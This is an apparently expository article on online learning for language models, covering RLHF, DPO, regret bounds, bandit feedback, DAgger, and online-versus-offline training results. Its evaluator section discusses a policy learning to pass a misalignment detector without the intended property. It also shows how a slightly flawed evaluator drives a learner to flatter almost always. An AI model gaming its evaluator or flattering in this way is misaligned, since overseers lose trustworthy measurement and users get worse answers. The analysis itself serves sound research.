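# Online learning with evaluation in the loop: how continuous feedback changes model training

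## How a training loop with feedback differs from training on a fixed dataset

Online learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model keeps changing as new data or feedback arrives. A standard example is a spam filter that adjusts each time its owner marks an email as junk. In offline training, which older literature calls batch learning, someone collects a dataset, an algorithm fits the model to it, and the model goes into use with few or no further changes. Large language models usually go through both, starting with a huge fixed collection of text. Later, the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and the scores are used to update the model, so evaluation is part of training rather than only a test at the end.

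### Training on a fixed dataset

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and so to every possible answer to a question. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, call this kind of rule a policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a language model's policy as a probability distribution over possible outputs. It is usually written π(y | x), the probability of output y given prompt x.

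The simplest way to adapt a language model to a task is supervised fine-tuning. The dataset pairs prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those answers. The model's own outputs are not used. The statistical theory behind this assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution (Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018, *Online Learning*). Under this assumption, the average error on a sample can be used to estimate the error on examples not yet collected.

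Classical online learning trains on examples as they arrive instead of on a fixed dataset. In each round of the spam example, the learner receives an email, predicts "spam" or "not spam", receives the right answer, measures its loss and updates. The usual measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight. The filter's predictions don't affect which emails arrive next, at least until spammers adapt to them. By contrast, a language model that trains on its own answers generates its own training data.

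### The loop in five steps

1. The current policy produces one or more outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. An evaluator scores them. It may be a test suite, a learned model, a person or a measure of user behaviour.
3. The training algorithm turns the scores into an update: a set of small adjustments that make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so.
4. The update changes the model.
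5. The changed model produces the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" The model answers 102, which is correct, with probability 0.4, and 62, the result of forgetting to carry the 4, with probability 0.6. It answers four times, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. If the batch contains both answers, the algorithm can raise the probability of 102, say to 0.5, and the updated model then generates the second batch.

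There is also a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that all four answers are 62. Many algorithms learn only from differences between answers to the same question, so they would learn nothing from such a batch. The model would stay at 0.4, and the second batch would come from the same poor distribution as the first. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on maths problems and skipped any question whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

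The chance of a right answer in the second batch is 0.5 or 0.4, depending on what came up in the first. The draws are therefore not independent, and after an update they come from a different distribution. In a stored dataset, the 501st answer is the same whatever the model learned from the first 500.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) puts the contrast in symbols. With X for the prompt and A for the outputs, the offline and online cases are

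$$\text{offline: } A_s \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid X_s) \qquad\qquad \text{online: } A_t \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid X_t)$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy, which produces every output in the offline dataset, and π_t is the policy after training on the first t − 1 observations. The prompts come from the same distribution in both cases, so only the distribution of outputs changes during online training. This is true of most laboratory training, but not once real users write the prompts, because what they ask next depends on the model's earlier answers.

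### Reward models, KL divergence and DPO

Lambert uses the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on answers that a program can check automatically, such as solutions to arithmetic problems. For tasks that no program can grade, such as writing a letter of condolence, developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Lambert's account of the standard recipe follows InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples. People then compare alternative outputs, in InstructGPT's case for 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output they prefer. Finally the policy writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the scores up. The reward model r usually expresses a preference as a difference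 between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

The reward model's score is a proxy for human judgement. To find out whether a rising proxy score means better answers, an experimenter needs a more trusted reference score that plays no part in training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used a "golden preference model" for this. That model is also learned, so its score is more trusted than the proxy but can still be wrong. When further training raises the proxy score while the reference score falls, the policy is overoptimised.

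Developers also track how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Their usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Let Q be the untrained model of the multiplication example, with 0.4 on the right answer and 0.6 on the wrong one, and let P be the same model after much training, with 0.9 and 0.1. Then

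$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.4} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 0.73 - 0.18 = 0.55$$

The KL divergence between two identical distributions is zero. The first small step, from 0.4 to 0.5, gives a divergence of only 0.02. Swapping P and Q gives 0.75 instead of 0.55, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one. In RLHF, the training objective is normally the reward minus β times the KL divergence. Developers choose β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Tang and colleagues compare training methods by how much quality each one gets for the same divergence from the starting policy.

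Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. For a chosen output y_c and a rejected output y_r the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting policy. At the start the two policies agree, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Take 102 as chosen and 62 as rejected, with β at 0.1: by the time the model has reached 0.9 and 0.1, the loss has fallen to 0.57. The formula rewards a widening gap between the two outputs, relative to where the gap began.

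The original DPO is offline. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, which often come from an older or different model, and the policy's outputs resemble these pairs less and less as training continues. Online DPO uses the same loss but collects new pairs during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, the best and worst become a new pair, and the updated policy generates the next answers.

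### Three questions that the word "online" blurs

"Online" has no settled meaning in this literature. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the models behind its social chat characters. It uses "online" for both reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs and experiments on live users, and "semi-online" for training on replies to stored conversations. It helps to ask separately who produced the data, when the feedback arrives, and whether the evaluator changes.

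*BPO* (2024) distinguishes "online" from "on-policy" training by which version of the model produced the data. A method is online if it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the model, and on-policy only if the samples always come from the current version. Lambert notes that people who work on preference training often use "on-policy" more loosely, for outputs from the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) with which preference training began, so a fixed DPO dataset can count as on-policy.

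Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the model that writes the training answers is refreshed. Their setup uses a separate copy of the model to write answers and syncs it with the model being trained after every s updates. Training is fully online at s = 1 and offline at s = ∞, where the copy never changes. They also tried s = 5, 10 and 100. At s = 100, the last update before a sync uses answers from a copy that is 99 updates old.

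A training loop can produce new scores at every step without collecting any new human feedback. Tang and colleagues point out that in the standard RLHF setup, the reward model was trained on the same preference dataset that an offline method would use directly. Online AI feedback, described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), avoids the cost of asking people by having a language model pick the better of two new answers at each iteration. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists active learning as another option, in which the training process selects the cases to send to annotators.

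Some evaluators stay the same throughout a run, such as an answer key or the reward model in the InstructGPT recipe. The online procedure in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* refits the reward model in every round, so the evaluator changes along with the policy.

| Method | Who produces the outputs | When feedback arrives | Does the evaluator change? |
|---|---|---|---|
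| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | Before training | No; the example answers stay fixed |
| Offline DPO | Usually an older or different model | Before training | No; the preference labels stay fixed |
| Online DPO | The current policy or a recent copy | During training | Usually not within a run |
| RLHF | The current policy or a recent copy | During training, from a model of earlier human choices | Not in the standard recipe; yes if developers refit the reward model between rounds |
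| Training on automatically checked answers | The current policy or a recent copy | During training | No, unless developers rewrite the checker |
| Training on live users | The deployed model | After release, often days later | Yes; users change, and developers refit the models that predict their behaviour |

The two forms of DPO use the same loss function but differ in where the outputs come from and when they are scored. Online DPO and RLHF have nearly the same entries in the table, even though their loss functions differ. An algorithm's row in the table may therefore be more useful than its name for predicting how a training run will behave.

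### Four jobs for an evaluator

The same evaluator can be used to supply the training signal, select among checkpoints, decide whether to release a model, or just monitor it. These uses differ in optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the process favours high scores, whatever produced them.

Optimization pressure is greatest on the scores used for training. Each update moves the policy towards outputs that scored well, including those that scored well by mistake, so the next batch contains more of them. Lanchantin and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps on open-ended questions, and over a run of that length, the effect of a small flaw in the evaluator can grow with repeated updates.

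A selector chooses among checkpoints that training has already produced. *Don't stop me now* (2026) separates the loss that trains the model, the criterion that picks a checkpoint and the metric that evaluates the pick, and varies each independently. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the choice as a decision under limited information, holding the training run fixed and varying the amount of validation data. Selection applies limited pressure, because a choice among 16 checkpoints passes at most four bits of information from the evaluator to the final model. But a selector adds little safety if it shares the flaws of the training signal. For open-ended questions, Lanchantin and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the same reward model that had trained it, on about 470 held-out prompts. New prompts can expose a policy that has memorised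 its training questions, but they are much less useful for detecting one that has learned what the reward model overrates, so it helps that other models judged the final results.

A gate only accepts or rejects each candidate. Each decision reveals at most one bit about the gate's data, so the pressure to overfit that data builds only as developers revise and try again. *Regimes* (2026) reports the results for 44 candidate changes to a system in an automated improvement loop. A preliminary check rejected one, a gate on development data rejected 27, a gate on held-out data rejected two, and the other 14 passed. Because the development gate rejected most of the candidates, there was little pressure to overfit the held-out data.

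The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* discusses why it matters whether a test for unintended aims in a model is kept out of training. In its analogy, someone looking for a French speaker asks people to translate a phrase, and the first to manage it does speak French. Bob instead puts up a poster promising £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French, and the first passer-by gets the sentence from ChatGPT. Training against a detector is like putting up the poster, because it gives the policy a way to pass the test without having the property it was meant to detect.

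The post also considers the objection that the detector may be weak and aligned models rare. If 1% of candidate models are aligned, and these are twice as likely to pass as the others, then only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Keeping the detector out of training preserves its accuracy, but that accuracy may be low. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, and that some of them are more useful for training than when held out for evaluation. The drawback is that developers lose some of their ability to measure what they have trained on.

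A monitored metric influences training only if someone acts on it, and in a company someone usually does. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained the policy with one kind of reward model and added a second kind when comparing candidates. Both kinds had learned from the same preference data, so they probably share some errors. The team measured the effect of new models in week-long experiments on users, and deployment also required a safety review. The team also tracked reply length, emoji use and other features, as well as how often the reward models scored a new version above the old one. On user traffic, that rate reached 70.7% for version 12, whose users engaged less deeply than the comparison group. The team has since aimed to keep the rate below 65%.

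## What online learning theory guarantees

The theory of online learning offers guarantees about learning from feedback that hold however the feedback arises. It describes learning as a game of T rounds:

1. The learner picks a point x_t from a set of permitted choices, for example the weights of a spam filter.
2. It sees a loss function ℓ_t, which gives every permitted choice a loss, and pays ℓ_t(x_t).
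3. It uses what it has seen so far to pick x_{t+1}.

The losses may be random, follow a trend, or come from someone who knows the algorithm and wants it to fail. The literature calls their source the adversary, even when nobody is behind it. An adversary can make every choice expensive, so no algorithm can promise a small total loss. The promise is about regret instead, the learner's loss compared with that of a fixed choice u:

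$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u)$$

When no u is named, regret is measured against the best u in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. A regret of √T averages 0.032 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. Because regret is relative to the best u, a no-regret learner may miss half the spam if every permitted filter does.

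Orabona's textbook *Online Learning: A Modern Introduction Using Convex Optimization* (2026) begins with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the loss is the squared error. Guessing the average of all earlier numbers keeps regret below 4 + 4 ln T, or about 32 after 1,000 rounds, for any sequence of numbers, even one where earlier numbers don't help predict later ones. This works because the best fixed guess in hindsight is also an average, and a new number barely changes it after many rounds.

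The same strategy, choosing whatever would have been best so far, can fail badly with other losses. Suppose the learner picks a number x from −1 to 1 each round and its loss is z_t·x, where z_t is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1. After round 1 the best choice so far is 1, which gives a loss of 1 in round 2. The best choice so far is then −1, which gives a loss of 1 in round 3, and the same thing happens every round after that. Over 1,000 rounds the learner's total loss is almost 1,000, while choosing 0 every time would have given a total loss of 0.

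### Online gradient descent

The remedy is to move only a little after each round. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, studied decisions that someone must make before knowing their cost, such as what a factory should produce before anyone knows what the goods will be worth. The learner takes a small step against the gradient g_t, the direction in which the latest loss rises fastest:

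$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \eta\, g_t\big)$$

Here η is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest permitted point if the step has left the permitted set. That set must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The losses must be convex too: a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. If D is the greatest distance between two permitted points and no gradient is larger than G, a suitable η gives

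$$\mathrm{Regret}_T \le D\,G\,\sqrt{T}$$

The proof follows the learner's distance from an arbitrary fixed choice u. Moving to the nearest permitted point never increases that distance, so

$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|x_t-\eta g_t-u\|^2 = \|x_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\langle g_t, x_t-u\rangle + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

The graph of a convex function lies above its tangents, which means that ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(u) ≤ ⟨g_t, x_t − u⟩. Putting this into the first line and rearranging gives

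$$\ell_t(x_t)-\ell_t(u) \le \frac{\|x_t-u\|^2-\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

When we add up all T rounds, the squared distances cancel except for the first, which is at most D², and the last, which is subtracted and so can only lower the bound. The regret is therefore at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, which equals DG√T when η = D/(G√T).

So whenever the learner does much worse than u, its next step takes it closer to u, and it cannot keep getting closer forever. In the alternating example, D is 2 and G is 1, so gradient descent's regret is at most 63 after 1,000 rounds, compared with almost 1,000 for the earlier strategy. Orabona shows that no algorithm can improve on DG√T by more than a constant factor if it must handle all convex losses of this kind.

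### Hedge: choosing among N options

Sometimes the learner has to choose among N options, called experts, such as ten finished spam filters. In each round, every expert has a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner sees all N losses after choosing.

No deterministic rule can guarantee a total loss close to that of the best option. With two options, the adversary can assign a loss of 1 to the one the rule is about to pick and 0 to the other in every round. Over T rounds, the rule loses T, while the better option loses at most T/2. The learner therefore has to choose at random, and the adversary has to fix the losses before the draw.

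The exponential-weights algorithm, or Hedge, starts with probability 1/N on each option. After each round it multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on that option's loss, then rescales them all to add up to 1:

$$p_{t+1,i} = \frac{p_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j} p_{t,j}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,j}}}$$

Hedge is a relative of gradient descent that measures distance by KL divergence. (Exponential weights also appear in the solution to RLHF's KL-penalised objective.) Its expected regret has two parts, as before:

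$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}_T] \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} = \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} \quad\text{for}\quad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}}$$

The ln N is the KL divergence between certainty about one option and the equal probabilities at the start.

With N = 10 options and T = 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so an option that loses 1 keeps 87% of its weight relative to one that loses nothing. Each part of the bound is about 17, so the expected regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 per round. If the best option loses 200 in total, Hedge loses at most 234 on average. With 1,000 options, the regret bound rises only to 59. When N and T are large, no algorithm can improve on this worst-case bound by even a constant factor.

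Orabona explains that if each loss arrives τ rounds late, the best achievable regret grows to the order of √(τT). A delay of 100 rounds therefore increases regret roughly tenfold, which matters for companies that wait days to learn how users responded.

### From low regret to good performance on new examples

Regret adds up losses during training, but developers usually care more about how the finished model does on new examples. Online-to-batch conversion connects the two. Draw T independent examples from one distribution, run an online algorithm through them once, and output the average of its choices, x̄ = (x_1 + … + x_T)/T. If F(x) is the expected loss of x on a new example and the losses are convex, then for every fixed u

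$$\mathbb{E}[F(\bar{x})] \le F(u) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)]}{T}$$

The algorithm picks x_t before it sees example t, so the loss of x_t on that example is an unbiased estimate of F(x_t). The average of F(x_t) over the run therefore exceeds F(u) by at most the regret per round. Because F is convex, the same bound holds for the average of the choices x_t. With gradient descent, the excess loss of this average choice over u is at most DG/√T.

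The algorithm is tested on each example before training on it. A second pass through the same data is no longer a fair test, because the algorithm has already learned from the answers.

That guarantee holds on average over possible samples. For losses between 0 and 1, Orabona also gives a version that holds with a chosen probability. For 1,000 choices and a probability of 95%, this version adds about 0.17 to the bound on their average loss, five times the 0.034 from the Hedge example. Chance in the sample can therefore matter more than the algorithm's regret.

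The conversion also gives no guarantee for any single x_t, including the last. Cutkosky (2019) fixed this in *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* by changing one step, computing the gradient at the running average of the choices. The latest average then has a guarantee whenever training stops.

This kind of argument can still hold when a model trains on its own answers. Cutkosky's argument requires only a noisy gradient of one fixed function that is correct on average at the current point. If prompts come from a fixed distribution and the evaluator never changes, the policy's expected loss is a fixed function, and fresh answers from the current policy can provide the gradient. But if users change what they ask because of the model, or developers refit the reward model, there is no longer one fixed function to minimise. Under further conditions, low regret can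 still lead repeated retraining to a stable point.

### Bandit feedback

The versions of gradient descent and Hedge described so far receive some information about choices they did not make. But when a reward model scores one answer, the policy gets no score for the other answers it might have written. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine they chose. In the foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi notes that spam filters have a similar problem, since users correct them only on emails that reach the inbox.

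Exp3, the bandit version of Hedge, fills in the missing losses with estimates. It divides the observed loss by the probability of the chosen action and records 0 for all the others. Suppose an action has probability 0.1 and a loss of 0.6. The estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which is correct on average but very noisy. The bound on expected regret becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}_T] \le \sqrt{2\,T N \ln N}$$

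With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 215, compared with 34 for Hedge. Bringing it down to 0.034 per round takes 40,000 rounds. A better algorithm removes the logarithm, but no algorithm can remove the factor √N. In *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004) extended gradient descent to this case, where the learner sees only the cost of the point it picked.

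For a language model, the factor √N is enormous. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 word pieces and each possible answer counts as a separate action. Even for answers one piece long, the Exp3 bound is no better than the trivial bound of T until about a million rounds. For answers ten pieces long, there are about 10⁴⁷ actions. Training works in practice because learning from one answer also changes the network's probabilities for similar answers, whereas Exp3 ignores similarity.

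### Policy regret: when the losses depend on earlier choices

The standard analysis of Exp3 assumes an oblivious adversary, one that fixes all the losses before the game begins. A person talking to a chatbot breaks this assumption because their next question depends on the chatbot's last answer.

Ordinary regret is hard to interpret when the loss depends on the learner's past actions. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) wrote the loss in round t as f_t(x_1, …, x_t), a function of all the learner's actions so far. Ordinary regret compares this loss with f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y), the loss from playing y in round t after the learner's real history. If the learner had played y in every round, the adversary would have reacted to those actions instead.

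An algorithm can even achieve low regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the adversary assigns every action the maximum loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action incurs the maximum loss in every round after the first, but its regret hardly grows because no other action would have done better in those rounds.

Arora and colleagues compare the learner instead with what would have happened if it had played y from the start:

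$$\text{Policy regret} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\Big] - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Policy regret is the same as ordinary regret when the adversary is oblivious. Against an unrestricted adaptive adversary, no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. To prove this, suppose the learner's first action is y with probability p. The adversary assigns every action a loss of 0 in round 1. In each later round, it assigns every action a loss of 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always playing some other action would have given a loss of 0. With ten actions, the adversary can choose y so that p is at least 0.1, which makes policy regret at least 99.9 after 1,000 rounds. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss within any one round. A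 user who gives up on a chatbot for good after a bad first answer resembles this adversary.

Guarantees become possible if the adversary forgets. Suppose the loss depends only on the current action and the m before it. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary bandit algorithm and make it play each chosen action for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the end of the block the algorithm receives the average loss as if it came from a single round. Only the first m rounds of a block can still reflect earlier actions. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, the new one has

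$$\text{Policy regret} \le \tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

Longer blocks mean fewer contaminated rounds but also fewer updates. For an algorithm whose regret grows as √J, the best block length grows as T^(1/3), and policy regret grows as T^(2/3). For example, with ten actions, a million rounds, a memory of one round and the Exp3 bound that the paper uses, √(7JN ln N), the bound on policy regret is lowest when blocks are about 29 rounds long. It is then about 0.10 per round, compared with 0.013 for ordinary regret. Dekel and others later proved that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate in this setting, even when the only effect of the past is a cost for switching actions.

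A company that shows users one model version for a week before judging it is doing something similar to this mini-batching. The guarantee would apply only if the effects of earlier versions wore off early in the week.

Low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which a learner earns 1/2 for playing the same action as in the last two rounds, 1 for switching after two equal actions, and 0 if its last two actions differed. Always playing the same action earns 1/2 a round, and no strategy can do better in the long run, because each switch that earns 1 is followed by a round that earns 0. But ordinary regret compares the 1/2 earned in each round with the 1 that switching would have earned, and ignores the 0 that would have followed, so it grows as T/2.

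The conflict disappears under conditions that may be more realistic. Arora and colleagues show that if both sides use stable no-regret algorithms, each side also has low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing a few recent moves changes its behaviour only slightly, as is the case for Hedge and Exp3.

### Policy regret in Markov games

In the results so far, the learner chooses a single action in each round. A Markov game is closer to a conversation because each round is an episode of several steps, and both sides' moves determine the state where the next step begins. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) examined how much an opponent may react before learning becomes impractical. In their results, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode.

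| Opponent's behaviour | Policy regret after T episodes |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | Grows in proportion to T in the worst case |
| Limited memory, but the way it reacts can change over time | At least of order √(T(SA)^H) in the worst case |
| Limited memory and a fixed way of reacting | At least of order min(T, A^(HS)) in the worst case |
| The same, with similar reactions to similar policies | Of order √T with a suitable algorithm |

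In the third case, A^(HS) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, even with only two actions, ten states and ten steps. If the learner can't use the opponent's reaction to one policy to predict its reaction to another, the learner may have to try a vast number of policies one by one.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T result to games in which neither side sees the full state, and proves that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in T. The algorithm fits a statistical model of both the game and the opponent, then plays the best policy under the most favourable model consistent with the data. It keeps that policy for an epoch. Epochs can double in length, but an epoch ends early if the data contradict the model. The opponent's memory may be limited to m episodes or fade geometrically.

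The rate is better than T^(2/3) because the assumptions are stronger. The opponent must follow a fixed rule, its reactions must vary smoothly with the learner's policy, and the observations must reveal enough about the hidden state. A large population of users might react roughly this way to small changes in a chatbot. A release gate does not react smoothly, because a tiny change in the model can turn a pass into a fail. Developers who rewrite their evaluator after finding a flaw break the assumption of a fixed rule.

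### Regret depends on the evaluator

Both kinds of regret add up the losses that the evaluator assigns. If the evaluator assigns lower losses to flattering answers, an algorithm with low regret will learn to give them.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose the evaluator's loss for any answer is always within ε of a trusted reference loss. The error can flatter the learner's choice by up to ε and penalise the best alternative by up to ε, so

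$$\text{Regret in reference losses} \le \text{Regret in evaluator losses} + 2\varepsilon T$$

With ten options and 1,000 rounds, an ε of 0.05 raises Hedge's bound from 34 to 134. After 100,000 rounds, the bound without ε is 339, and ε adds 10,000. Longer training reduces the first amount per round, but the amount ε adds stays at 0.1 per round.

The second term can be large enough to matter. Suppose careful answers have a reference loss of 0.30 and an evaluator loss of 0.35, while flattering answers have 0.39 and 0.34. The evaluator is off by only 0.05 in each case, but a no-regret learner choosing between the two will end up flattering almost all the time. Each time it does, its reference loss is 0.09 higher than if it had answered carefully. This increase doesn't show up in its regret in evaluator losses.

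### What neural networks break

Convexity is the assumption that large neural networks violate most clearly. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their average, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. Online-to-batch conversion averages the learner's choices, so it can produce a bad network from good ones.

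The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, and its regret after 1,000 rounds is 1,000. If both weights must stay between −1 and 1, DG is 16, and DG√T would give an incorrect upper bound of 506. Real training avoids this problem by starting from random weights, but the step in the proof that used tangents is still invalid.

Another doubtful assumption is that the set of permitted choices has a finite diameter, D. Orabona notes that this set is unbounded in most machine learning applications, so D may be infinite. Good results on ordinary datasets cannot replace a proof, because those datasets are not adversarial. For example, Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, fails on some sequences of losses, even convex ones.

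Hedge does not need the networks to be convex, because it uses only the loss of each one. In principle it could choose among all possible settings of a billion 16-bit weights. The natural logarithm of the number of settings is about 11 billion, so the bound would start to improve on the trivial one after about 5.5 billion rounds. But this is computationally infeasible, because Hedge would have to keep a separate probability for each of 2^(16 billion) networks. For ten finished checkpoints it needs only ten probabilities, and the bound of 34 after 1,000 rounds applies however the developers trained them, provided that all ten receive a score in every round and the losses do not depend on earlier choices.

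## Why training on the model's own outputs gives different results

When a model acts in several steps, each action changes the situation it faces next, so its losses depend on its earlier choices. A model that imitates an expert learns from situations the expert reached. When it acts on its own, it reaches other situations that its training may not have prepared it for.

### Compounding error and DAgger

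Suppose a model learns to drive by imitation and makes a mistake on 1% of steps, over a drive of 100 steps. If it recovers from every mistake at once, it spends one step off course on average. If its first mistake throws it off for good, it spends about 37:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^{t}\big) \approx 37.2$$

Here 1 − 0.99^t is the chance that the model has made a mistake by step t.

The model can fail to recover from a mistake because the recordings contain hardly any examples of steering back from the verge. An expert driver stays on the road. The 1% error rate applies to situations the expert reached, and it may be far higher at the verge.

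Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the general bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the imitator's error rate in situations the expert encounters, and T the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The imitator's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and on some problems the excess comes close to that limit. For example, a driver that has an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and never recovers from an error spends an average of about 0.5 steps off course in a 100-step drive. Doubling the drive to 200 steps quadruples that average to about 2.

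Their remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects the expert's advice in situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, mistakes included.
3. For every situation that came up, the expert supplies the action it would have taken.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far.
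5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the final policy is the one that does best on validation data.

Step 4 amounts to choosing the policy that would have been best so far. This strategy failed badly on alternating losses, but it works here because Ross and colleagues assume losses that curve upwards everywhere, like the squared error in the guessing game. A policy's loss in round i measures how much it disagrees with the expert in the situations that the i-th policy reached. Low regret then means that the policies, each in its own situations, do almost as well on average as the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of them does no worse than the average, so DAgger has found a policy that does well in the situations its own actions lead to.

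If ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u doesn't grow with the length of the task, so the bound grows only in proportion to T. With u = 1, the bound for the 100-step drive is a single step. But if the expert can't recover, for example because the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

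### Online and offline training at equal KL divergence

A language model also builds on its own earlier output, one word piece at a time. But standard RLHF has no equivalent of DAgger's expert. Since its reward model learns from the same comparisons that offline DPO uses, it isn't obvious that online training adds anything.

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on four public preference datasets: one of summaries, one of chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena, and two from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their golden preference model, rather than human judges, relabelled all the pairs. The online and offline runs used the same loss, a relative of DPO's called IPO, and differed only in where the answers came from. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online runs generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent. Their peak win rate was higher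 on all four datasets, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness. The comparison favoured the offline runs, because the team pooled their results from many settings but used a single configuration for the online runs.

To test whether online runs did better because they saw a wider range of answers, the team saved everything an online run had generated and trained an offline run on it. Training on this data in its original order reproduces the online run. When the data was shuffled, the offline run saw the same answers and labels, but on most datasets it did little better than with the original pairs. The exception was Chat Arena, where training on the shuffled data nearly closed the gap between offline and online runs.

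Better answers didn't help either. Offline training barely improved on the starting policy when both answers in every pair came from the finished online policy, which was very good. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting policy worked better, so it seems to matter that the learner sees answers it might have given.

The team also tried a simpler loss that just imitates the better answer in each pair. Online training kept its lead except on Chat Arena, but shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. With this loss, the range of answers may therefore explain much of the difference. Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

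Surprisingly, the online-trained policies wrote better answers than the offline-trained ones but were worse at judging between stored answers. A policy can judge between two answers by picking the one whose probability has risen more since the start of training. On the stored pairs, offline-trained policies agreed with the golden model 60–70% of the time, and online-trained policies less than 50%.

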